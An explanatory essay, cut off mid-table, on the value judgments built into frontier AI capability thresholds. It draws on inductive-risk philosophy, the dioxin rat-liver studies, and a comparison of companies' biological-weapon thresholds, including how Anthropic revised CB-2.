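# Value judgments inside AI capability thresholds

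## What a capability threshold is and which choices it contains

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which specified safeguards or restrictions are required. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through the hard steps of making a pathogen, the public will not get access to it until filters block requests for such help. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also state what they will do when a model reaches one. Thresholds resemble engineering limits, such as the load rating of a bridge, and setting them takes a good deal of technical work. But they also depend on decisions that tests alone cannot settle: whose misuse counts, what to compare the model with, which errors to tolerate and how much harm is too much.

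Such thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both boundaries move as models improve. The first definition can miss a system with specialised training, in biology for example, that has a dangerous ability in its own field but mediocre general scores.

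Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own and to state the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, lists twelve published frameworks, nine of which have capability thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of a risk management framework for frontier AI in July 2026.

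California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer in California risks a fine of up to one million dollars each time it violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. Developers also keep changing these frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, one of the oldest.

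### From threat scenario to safeguard

Setting a capability threshold begins with a threat scenario. Analysts either take a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and trace the steps that would lead to it, or start from something a model does well and ask who could abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends doing both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions a division of biological attacks into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The developer then asks at which stages would-be attackers fail today, and which of those stages a model could help them complete. The threshold is a written description of the model's ability to provide that help.

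To test for the ability, evaluators may ask the model questions that they have also put to experts, watch it carry out a task by itself, or compare people who work with it to people who work without it. A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include a commitment to draw out the model's full abilities. Someone must then decide from the results whether the model has the ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can seldom check this step, because companies often rely on internal tests that they don't share.

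If the verdict is yes, the developer must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned, against theft. Others restrict what users can do with the model. The developer then judges separately whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold and calls the whole arrangement "if-then": if the ability appears, then the protection must follow. OpenAI publicly reported the first of these judgments on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had become the first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The order of the steps matters most when a company plans to offer the weights for download, because nobody can recall them afterwards, a point *International AI Safety Report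 2026* (2026) stresses.

### Why developers limit abilities and not risks

A risk threshold is more direct than a capability threshold because it sets a limit on the probability and size of harm rather than on what a model can do. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern harm to society itself and let a regulator hold cyberattacks and pathogens to the same standard. However, they advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now.

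Their reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Aviation regulators have empirical data and failure modes that engineers understand, but frontier AI has few past incidents to count, and its worst outcomes are rare and perhaps unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

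Compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to measure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pick out models for closer scrutiny. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of fewer calculations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise that is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe.

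A formula shows what the compromise leaves out. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with the model and without it, added up over all the types of attack. Take some invented numbers. A thousand attempts a year, a success rate of 1 per cent and damage of $10 million per success make an expected $100 million a year. If a model lifts the success rate to 2 per cent, the figure doubles to $200 million. If easy access to the model also doubles the number of attempts, it reaches $400 million.

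A test of the model's abilities bears mainly on *P*, and gives only partial information about it. If an attack needs every step to succeed, *P* is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked. Five steps with even odds give a *P* of about 3 per cent. If a model makes one of those steps certain, *P* rises to about 6 per cent, so a spectacular result on one step may change *P* only modestly. How many people will try and how much harm a success would do are facts about the world outside the model.

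Anyone who sets a capability threshold therefore assumes something about *N* and *h*, even if they don't write it down. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. They propose first agreeing on an acceptable risk, then modeling the routes to harm and working out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Two years later, this is still hard to do. Anterola and colleagues obtained figures for cyberattacks, but they used illustrative parameter values, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

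### One sentence with five blanks

Most thresholds for misuse are claims about uplift. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a baseline, and the baseline is the tools and knowledge that the person would have without the model. In full, such a claim has this general form:

> The model gives [actor] [this much help], compared with [baseline], towards [harm], as shown by [evidence].

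Thresholds for what a model might do by itself, such as automating AI research, fit the sentence less well because there is no human attacker to put in the first blank, but the other four blanks still need to be filled. Measurement can help fill each blank but can't settle any of them completely.

| Blank | What measurement can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Testers can recruit novices, experts or both, and record how each group performs with the model. | The results do not determine whether a little help to many novices matters more than a lot of help to one state programme. |
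| Amount of help | A trial can estimate how far the model raises a group's rate of success, with a margin of error. | Whether a rise from 5 to 10 per cent is enough to call for safeguards depends on how one weighs the harm against the cost of the safeguards. |
| Baseline | Testers can repeat the task with a search engine, with an older AI model or with neither, and report each difference. | Which of those differences should count is a decision about what to accept as already given, including what competitors have released. |
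| Harm | Analysts can trace which tasks lead towards a harm and estimate, often loosely, the deaths or losses that would follow. | No estimate settles which harms deserve a threshold, or how to weigh deaths against medical research that a restriction would slow. |
| Evidence | With enough data, statisticians can work out how often a test with a given pass mark will err in either direction. | Where to put the pass mark depends on which error is worse: a miss, which treats a model as below the threshold when it is above it, or a false alarm, which does the reverse. |

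Philosophers discuss the choice in the last row in terms of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence does not prove it.

Published thresholds often leave some choices open. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many do not specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Of the three cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues classified, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, only Google DeepMind's includes a baseline for comparison. People who run trials then make the missing choices themselves, perhaps without noticing. They settle the actor when they recruit undergraduates, and the baseline when they let the control group use a search engine. These choices also affect one another. An expert with a laboratory may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a beginner past a difficulty,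 so the same model can show large uplift in one trial and none in another, and both results can be correct.

To fill in the harm blank, someone must decide before any test which dangers get a threshold at all. The Frontier Model Forum reserves frameworks for severe, large-scale harms that have a credible pathway and could be sudden or irreversible. The model must also add something to the harm that existing tools do not. The Forum considers such risks generally acknowledged across countries. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that this focus sidelines slower harms, including large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. Part of the disagreement is empirical, since they also think the cumulative effects of ordinary use are the more likely danger. But even if the two sides agreed on every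 probability, they could still disagree about whether discrimination should get a threshold as a pandemic does.

### Three claims about value judgments

People who complain that thresholds are "really" about values may mean any of three things, and evidence for one lends little support to the others.

They may mean that thresholds contain value judgments. Koessler and colleagues list what anyone who sets an acceptable level of risk has to weigh: harms against benefits, the cost of reducing the risk, and misses against false alarms. A developer who states the threshold as an ability, without numbers, still makes these trade-offs. The claim is not in itself a criticism. A bridge's load rating includes a safety margin, and the size of that margin reflects a judgment about lives and money that few people find objectionable.

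A further claim is that these judgments are hidden, and the wording of the frameworks supports it fairly strongly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and no company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that does not state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have little to examine. Raman and colleagues also warn that capability tests can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues' scores involve judgment and cover only what companies publish, so a company may have worked out more in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, openly says that the question of acceptable risk extends to societal values and democratic decision-making, but a reader usually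 cannot find out which values went into a particular threshold.

The remaining claim is that the wrong people make the judgments. Reading the frameworks cannot establish this, because the claim depends on a premise about who has the right to decide. Koessler and colleagues supply one when they argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limit, since the harms would fall on people outside the company. This problem can exist without the problem of hidden judgments, and the reverse is also true. A company could publish its exact risk tolerance and still lack the right to impose it on everyone else. A parliament with that right could hide its choice in a technical annex. The cases that follow test the first two claims, that thresholds contain value judgments and that these are hidden. The last sections discuss who should make them.

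## The dioxin studies and the argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether scientists can accept a claim without judging how bad it would be to get it wrong. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) presents the best-known argument that they cannot. It aims to show that ethical judgments are part of scientific method itself.

Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. They were that science can't exist unless somebody values it, that scientists choose their problems according to what they care about, and that scientists have prejudices like everyone else. His opponents could answer that deciding to do science or to study a particular problem comes before the science begins, and that prejudice is a fault good method tries to remove. Rudner wanted an argument that would hold even for a scientist with no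 prejudices.

### Rudner's premises

His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

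Most of the dispute concerns the first and fourth premises. Rudner supports the fourth with two examples from quality control. We would want very high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves that question.

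Statisticians express the choice as a significance level, which is the rate at which a test would give false alarms if there were no real effect. At the common level of 5 per cent, a harmless chemical would appear harmful in about one test in twenty. Rudner quotes an admission in a textbook of his day that such levels became established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification.

Rudner left it to sociologists and psychologists to determine whether scientists consciously weigh ethics whenever they accept a hypothesis. A researcher who uses a 5 per cent significance level out of habit may never think about the cost of errors, but the habit still trades false positives against false negatives. Rudner thought scientists should make this choice openly, because making it unconsciously leaves part of the scientific method uncontrolled.

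### How the cost of errors sets a cut-off

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the problem its name, inductive risk, in 1965. He divided the results of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis into four types, two of them correct and two mistaken, and argued that nobody can say what a good rule of acceptance is without first putting a value on each. For a capability threshold, the four results look like this:

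| | The model is above the threshold | The model is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer adds safeguards** | Correct | False alarm, at cost *F* |
| **The developer does not** | Miss, at cost *M* | Correct |

*M* is the extra loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, after subtracting the losses the safeguards would have caused. *F* is the extra loss from restricting a model that did not need safeguards, such as research that users could not do.

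Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the model is above the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the developer does not, the only possible mistake is a miss, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

$$p \times M > (1 - p) \times F$$

Solving for *p* gives the cut-off above which the developer should act:

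$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

This applies the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the best expected result, which Jeffrey (1956) set out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner. Jeffrey noted that the rule needs only the ratio of such differences in value. Someone applying it therefore has to say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but doesn't have to put a dollar figure on a pandemic.

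| A miss costs | Cut-off *p*\* | Verdict if *p* = 0.05 | Verdict if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 0.5 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 9 times as much | 0.1 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 99 times as much | 0.01 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. If both put the probability at 5 per cent, the one who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm will leave the model alone, and the one who considers it 99 times as bad will restrict it. More testing might bring them together by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1, but at 5 per cent they disagree only about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A low cut-off also means accepting many false alarms. If a hundred models each had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a developer using the strictest cut-off in the table would restrict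 all of them to catch, on average, one dangerous model.

The formula needs a value for *p*, and Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians thought such numbers often had no justification. For those cases, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a rule called minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the choice above, the worst loss is *F* with safeguards and *M* without them, so minimax favours safeguards whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, however unlikely the miss. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he allowed that it might sometimes be wise. Minimax still requires value judgments, because without *p* the choice depends entirely on how bad each loss is judged to be.

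### Three readings of the same rat livers

Rudner and Hempel focused on the last step of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists face the same problem much earlier, when they choose methods and when they record and interpret data. Her paper revived the subject, and the journal *Philosophy of Science* chose it as one of 30 papers for its ninetieth-anniversary collection (MSUToday, *Philosophy professor honored for influential research on values in science*, 2023).

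Her examples come from research on dioxins, a class of widespread pollutants, and particularly on TCDD, the most toxic of them. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats daily doses of TCDD for two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan, and then examined their organs for tumours. EPA (2003), a draft assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency, calls it the most cited cancer study of TCDD and the basis of many risk assessments.

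Much of the argument concerned the livers of the female rats. Pathologists examined the same slides at least three times. Kociba's team published the first reading. Robert Squire made the second in 1980 for the EPA, and a panel of seven pathologists made the third in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of rats in which each reading found liver tumours, benign or malignant (percentages added here):

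| Daily dose per kg of body weight | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Nobody repeated the experiment between readings, so the differences come from how the pathologists classified what they saw, which they found difficult. By 1990 they had a new classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, but the seven still disagreed and settled the matter by vote. Their published report described agreement among four of the seven as a consensus.

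A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will seldom raise a false alarm but will probably miss some cancers, while one who calls every borderline growth cancerous will do the reverse. Since regulators relied on these slides, the first habit tends to lead to weaker limits on dioxin, harming public health, and the second to stricter limits, costing industry money. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee such consequences ought to take them into account when a slide is ambiguous.

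An obvious remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose. A pathologist's strictness or leniency would then affect all groups alike, and the difference between them would stay roughly the same. Douglas favours this kind of blinding where it works, but it could not fully work here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers in other ways. A trained pathologist could recognise those slides, which also had the most borderline growths.

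The counts in the table do not establish bias, even though the regulator's reading found the most tumours and the industry's the fewest. The 1990 panel used different standards from its predecessors, and Squire found many more tumours than Kociba in the undosed rats too, which suggests that he had a broader definition of a tumour rather than a wish to incriminate dioxin. Douglas's argument does not depend on bias, because even an honest pathologist has to decide how to classify a borderline slide.

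### Choosing a significance level

The same table shows why the significance level matters. On all three readings, the rats that received 1 nanogram had no more tumours than the undosed rats, while those that received 10 or 100 nanograms had significantly more. Regulators who believe there is a safe dose would estimate it from the highest dose without a significant effect, which here is 1 nanogram.

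If toxicologists demanded a significance level of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, however, the result at 10 nanograms would no longer be significant on the 1990 reading of the slides. A standard test on those counts (9 of 50 against 2 of 86) gives a probability of about 0.2 per cent that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The supposedly safe dose would rise from 1 nanogram to 10, even though the slides were the same. Douglas notes that toxicologists usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so missing a real effect makes the safe dose at least ten times too high.

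A significance level limits how often a test raises false alarms when there is no effect, whereas the cut-off *p*\* in the formula concerns how likely the effect is given the evidence. Choosing either one still involves deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, and Douglas agrees that scientists should want them, but they are expensive. A two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million when she wrote.

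### A safe dose or a straight line

Her last example matters most for regulation. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has a threshold, meaning a dose below which it causes no cancer. Such a threshold would be a fact about the body, unlike a capability threshold, which people set. The alternative is to assume that there is no threshold and draw a straight line from the results at high doses down to zero, so that every dose carries some risk and smaller doses carry less.

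Each side had a respectable general principle behind it. Toxicologists traditionally hold that the dose makes the poison, but research on radiation had shown that one damaged cell can start a tumour, so no dose of radiation is perfectly safe. US agencies had extended the straight-line model to chemicals that damage DNA in a similar way. Dioxin doesn't fit either pattern neatly, since it seems to promote the growth of cells that are already cancerous without causing the original damage.

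The rat data also supported both sides. In the 1990 reading, 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at 10 nanograms, and all 18 at 100, showed signs of acute poisoning, while livers at lower doses showed none. If the poisoning caused the tumours, by killing cells and forcing the liver to regenerate quickly, a dose too small to poison the liver should cause no tumours. Critics replied that the poisoning might only accompany the cancer, and that dioxin also promoted tumours in other organs. They added that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1 per cent increase, which would be serious in a population of millions.

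A later government study did not remove this last difficulty. The National Toxicology Program's *Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of 2,3,7,8-Tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD)*, which went to peer review in 2004, used more dose levels and found one benign liver tumour (adenoma) among 53 female rats at 46 nanograms, 13 among 53 at 100, and none at 22 or below. The absence of tumours at the lower doses does not establish that these doses are safe, because if the true rate were 1 per cent, a group of 53 rats would still show no tumours more than half the time.

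The choice of model had the largest consequences. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that used the straight line, such as the United States. The choice between readings of the slides has a modest effect by comparison. If one draws a straight line from the undosed rats to those on 10 nanograms, the 1980 reading makes dioxin a little more than twice as dangerous as the 1990 reading does. The choice of model was also a background assumption, and the experiment could give least help with it.

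The straight-line model also requires regulators to state how much risk is acceptable, because it assumes that every dose carries some risk. US regulators had chosen a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Regulators who assume a safe dose can set a limit without stating an acceptable risk. That limit seems to be only a finding about rats, but assuming a safe dose also puts the public at risk if the assumption is wrong.

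### Direct and indirect roles for values

Douglas distinguishes two roles for values, to answer the worry that scientists could believe whatever suits them if values belong in the laboratory. Values play a direct role when they are the reason for a choice. For example, a scientist might reject an experiment because it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent, whatever the experiment might reveal. Most philosophers already accepted that values could play a direct role in choosing what to study, ruling out unethical methods and deciding how to use the results.

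In an indirect role, values bear only on the consequences of error. They help determine how much evidence a scientist should require, but they are not themselves evidence. Douglas repeats Hempel's warning that wanting something to be true is never a reason to think that it is. The indirect role also shrinks as the evidence improves, because the consequences of error hardly matter when there is almost no chance of being wrong. Where an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in some basic physics, scientists need not consider ethical consequences.

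Under Douglas's distinction, a developer may not conclude that a model is below a capability threshold because the launch is worth a great deal of money. That would use a value directly, as though it were evidence. The developer may use a value indirectly, for example by requiring strong evidence of danger before it restricts the model, on the grounds that a restriction would slow medical research. But a company could also count its own lost revenue among the harms of a false alarm, and so justify a high cut-off while still using values only indirectly. Douglas's distinction does not settle whose losses belong in the formula or how heavily to count them.

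In a later essay, Douglas goes further and calls value-free science unacceptable in areas that inform public policy. Her 2000 paper gives two reasons why scientists should not leave the consequences to whoever uses their results. First, people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes. Second, officials who receive only a final tumour count do not know what risks the pathologists took in producing it, so they cannot weigh those risks.

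### Should scientists report only probabilities?

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses. Their task, he argued, is to report how probable each hypothesis is.

He asks us to imagine a test that gives a definite probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on whether a doctor wants to give the vaccine to children or a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone does not help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own cut-off.

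Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He said that a scientist who announces that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so has made the same kind of value judgment again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. I think most readers will side with Jeffrey, because a forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of rain without first settling whether 70 is certainly the right number.

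Philosophers still defend versions of his view. Hatchwell does so in *Individual values and inductive risk*, drawing on recent theories of rational belief. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) argues that an ideal scientist who reasoned entirely in probabilities would not have to make ethical judgments, but sometimes should.

Jeffrey himself admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of probability, that it would be hard to carry out even with one, and that it looked nothing like science as people practise it. Douglas's slides illustrate a more specific problem, which is that a pathologist has to decide which livers have tumours before anyone can calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer. The doctor and the vet can choose their own cut-offs, but they cannot undo the pathologist's choices, which have already affected the probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy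 advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

### Does science have its own standard of proof?

Isaac Levi defended the first premise against Jeffrey and attacked the fourth. He argued in 1960 that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. Audi (1982) develops the point in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, using Rudner's example. A scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until there is more evidence, because whether the hypothesis is scientifically acceptable is a separate question from whether it is reasonable to give people the drug.

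Levi also held that the rules of scientific inference could set the minimum probability for acceptance. He thought that scientists make a value judgment when they commit to those rules, but need make no others after that. At the time, he left open whether the rules would give every investigator the same minimum. Audi adds that Rudner never showed that the standard has to be moral, since scientists might adopt it purely to gain reliable knowledge.

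This is a reasonable account of belief. It works less well for a capability threshold, because a safety framework deliberately ties the verdict to an action. Audi mentions, as an example, a rule never to accept a hypothesis with a probability below 0.99. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model is above the threshold, and safeguards follow only when scientists accept it. By the cut-off formula, the rule then implies that a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. If the hypothesis is instead that the model is below the threshold, and scientists must accept it before the developer can do without safeguards, the same rule implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The standard of proof is the same in both cases, so somebody has to make a separate choice about which side bears the burden of proof.

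### Can careful wording avoid the choice?

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests that scientists can avoid these decisions by stating their uncertainty openly. If the evidence does not establish that dioxin is safe at 1 nanogram, they can say that it may be safe and explain what the answer depends on. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require them to put a probability on everything. He takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments.

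*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* is a direct reply, and one of its objections is that the IPCC still has to translate scientific claims for its audience. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold more generally that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For example, a scientist who hedges by putting the probability of danger somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent is less likely to be wrong than one who says 12 per cent, but is less useful to anyone whose cut-off is 10 per cent.

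Hedging is still useful. If the 1990 panel had reported how many slides were borderline and how its members voted on each, regulators could have seen how much depended on those judgments. Betz's advice is sound for any report in which the scientist is free to conclude "we don't know".

### When someone has to say yes or no

A developer with a capability threshold cannot avoid choosing safeguards when its evaluators disagree. The model will have either the stronger safeguards or the weaker ones, and leaving the current ones in place has the same consequences as deciding to keep them. Rudner's conclusion is therefore hardest to avoid in this kind of case, even if he was wrong about science in general.

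Jeffrey's proposal is the most defensible, as a way of dividing the work. Evaluators could report the probability that a model is above the threshold, and someone else could set and publish the cut-off, much as US chemical regulation separates assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Outsiders could then see that a company with a cut-off of 0.5 treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, and object if they disagree. Levi's distinction also helps, because it allows an evaluator to doubt that a model is dangerous and still think that it should have safeguards.

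Evaluators cannot hand over every choice under this division. They could repeat their analysis under different assumptions and report all the results, as Douglas's table does for the three readings. But three readings, two significance levels and two dose models already make twelve combinations, and testing an AI model involves many more decisions, such as how to grade a half-correct answer or when to stop trying to draw out an ability. Evaluators will have to make most of these decisions themselves, but they can at least record the ones that could change the verdict and say which error they were trying harder to avoid.

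## Novices, experts and states: whose misuse a biological threshold counts

A developer that has decided how much evidence it needs must also decide whose misuse that evidence should cover. A model may help beginners but not experts, or it may greatly help a virologist but do little for a student who can't tell its good advice from its bad. The threshold's actor class, meaning the kind of person or group whose uplift counts, determines which of these results calls for safeguards. Biological and chemical thresholds are useful for studying this choice because they usually name the actor.

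### Who counts at each company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) lists its member companies' biological thresholds as of May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds, and the newer wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI may also have changed its wording in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026, though the events that prompted that rewrite involved hacking, not biology.

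| Company and date of wording | Less skilled or poorer actors | More capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | "Novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", whom the model meaningfully helps to create known threats | "An expert" whom the model enables to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", whom the model significantly helps to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "A well-resourced team" that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist |
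| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | "A low-resourced actor" who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties, thanks to help with dual-use laboratory procedures | None in the Forum's list |
| Meta, May 2025 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" that become able to carry out complex chemical and biological work | Highly skilled actors, in scenarios that the Forum left out of its list |

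(STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A dual-use procedure has both peaceful and harmful applications.)

The Frontier Model Forum describes the thresholds for less capable actors as slight variations on the idea that a model should not significantly enable people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. But some of the variations change whose misuse counts. Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources, while OpenAI's refers to skill. A virologist with a doctorate and no money is low-resourced but hardly a novice. A rich group whose members have only undergraduate degrees has resources but lacks specialised skill. Anthropic's 2025 wording explicitly covered attackers with funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise.

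Microsoft, also on the Forum's list, assigns its highest level, Critical, to a model that gives an expert meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous new threat. It assigns the same level to a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person who wants to make a known one, and so treats the two as equally serious. An evaluator can test whether a model does either of these things, but no test could show that they belong at the same level.

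### How Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons in the hands of people with basic technical training. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test, produce and spread a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

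Anthropic explains these phrases in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes. A small number of specialists means, for example, hundreds. The weapon must be able to cause an event about as bad as COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic has changed the definition of this second threshold twice since it added one in March 2025:

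| Date | Whose uplift counts | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (then called CBRN-4) | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Substantial uplift to their ability to develop weapons | No comparison with a past disaster |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
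| May 2026 | A well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist | Enough to replace the specialist through the whole process | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

(The last row follows the text of July 2026, whose list of changes includes none to this threshold.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had already dropped the explicit reference to states. The May revision went further, because a state programme that employs leading specialists does not need a model to replace them. Even if the model greatly speeds up the programme's work, that gain does not count towards CB-2. Anthropic defined the relevant group similarly in its risk summary for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, which considered the uplift of "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons".

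Anthropic says it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi says the revised threshold is strictly harder to cross and calls the change a weakening of the policy. He also doubts the reasoning behind it, arguing that a shortage of brilliant virologists is one of many barriers to creating a new pathogen, and that a well-funded state might have a chance with second-tier virologists.

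His objection to the reasoning is strong, since a model could remove several lesser barriers and still not replace the specialist. But "strictly harder" is not quite right, because the new threshold requires more help from the model but less harm. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold, but would not have crossed the February one.

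### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic had to apply it to a model near the threshold. The company released the model in June 2026 as both Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model does not cross CB-2.

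These claims are compatible, because uplift compares a team that has the model with the same team without it, whereas CB-2 compares the model with a specialist. Suppose that teams have these chances of making a new weapon (all four numbers are invented):

| | Without the model | With the model |
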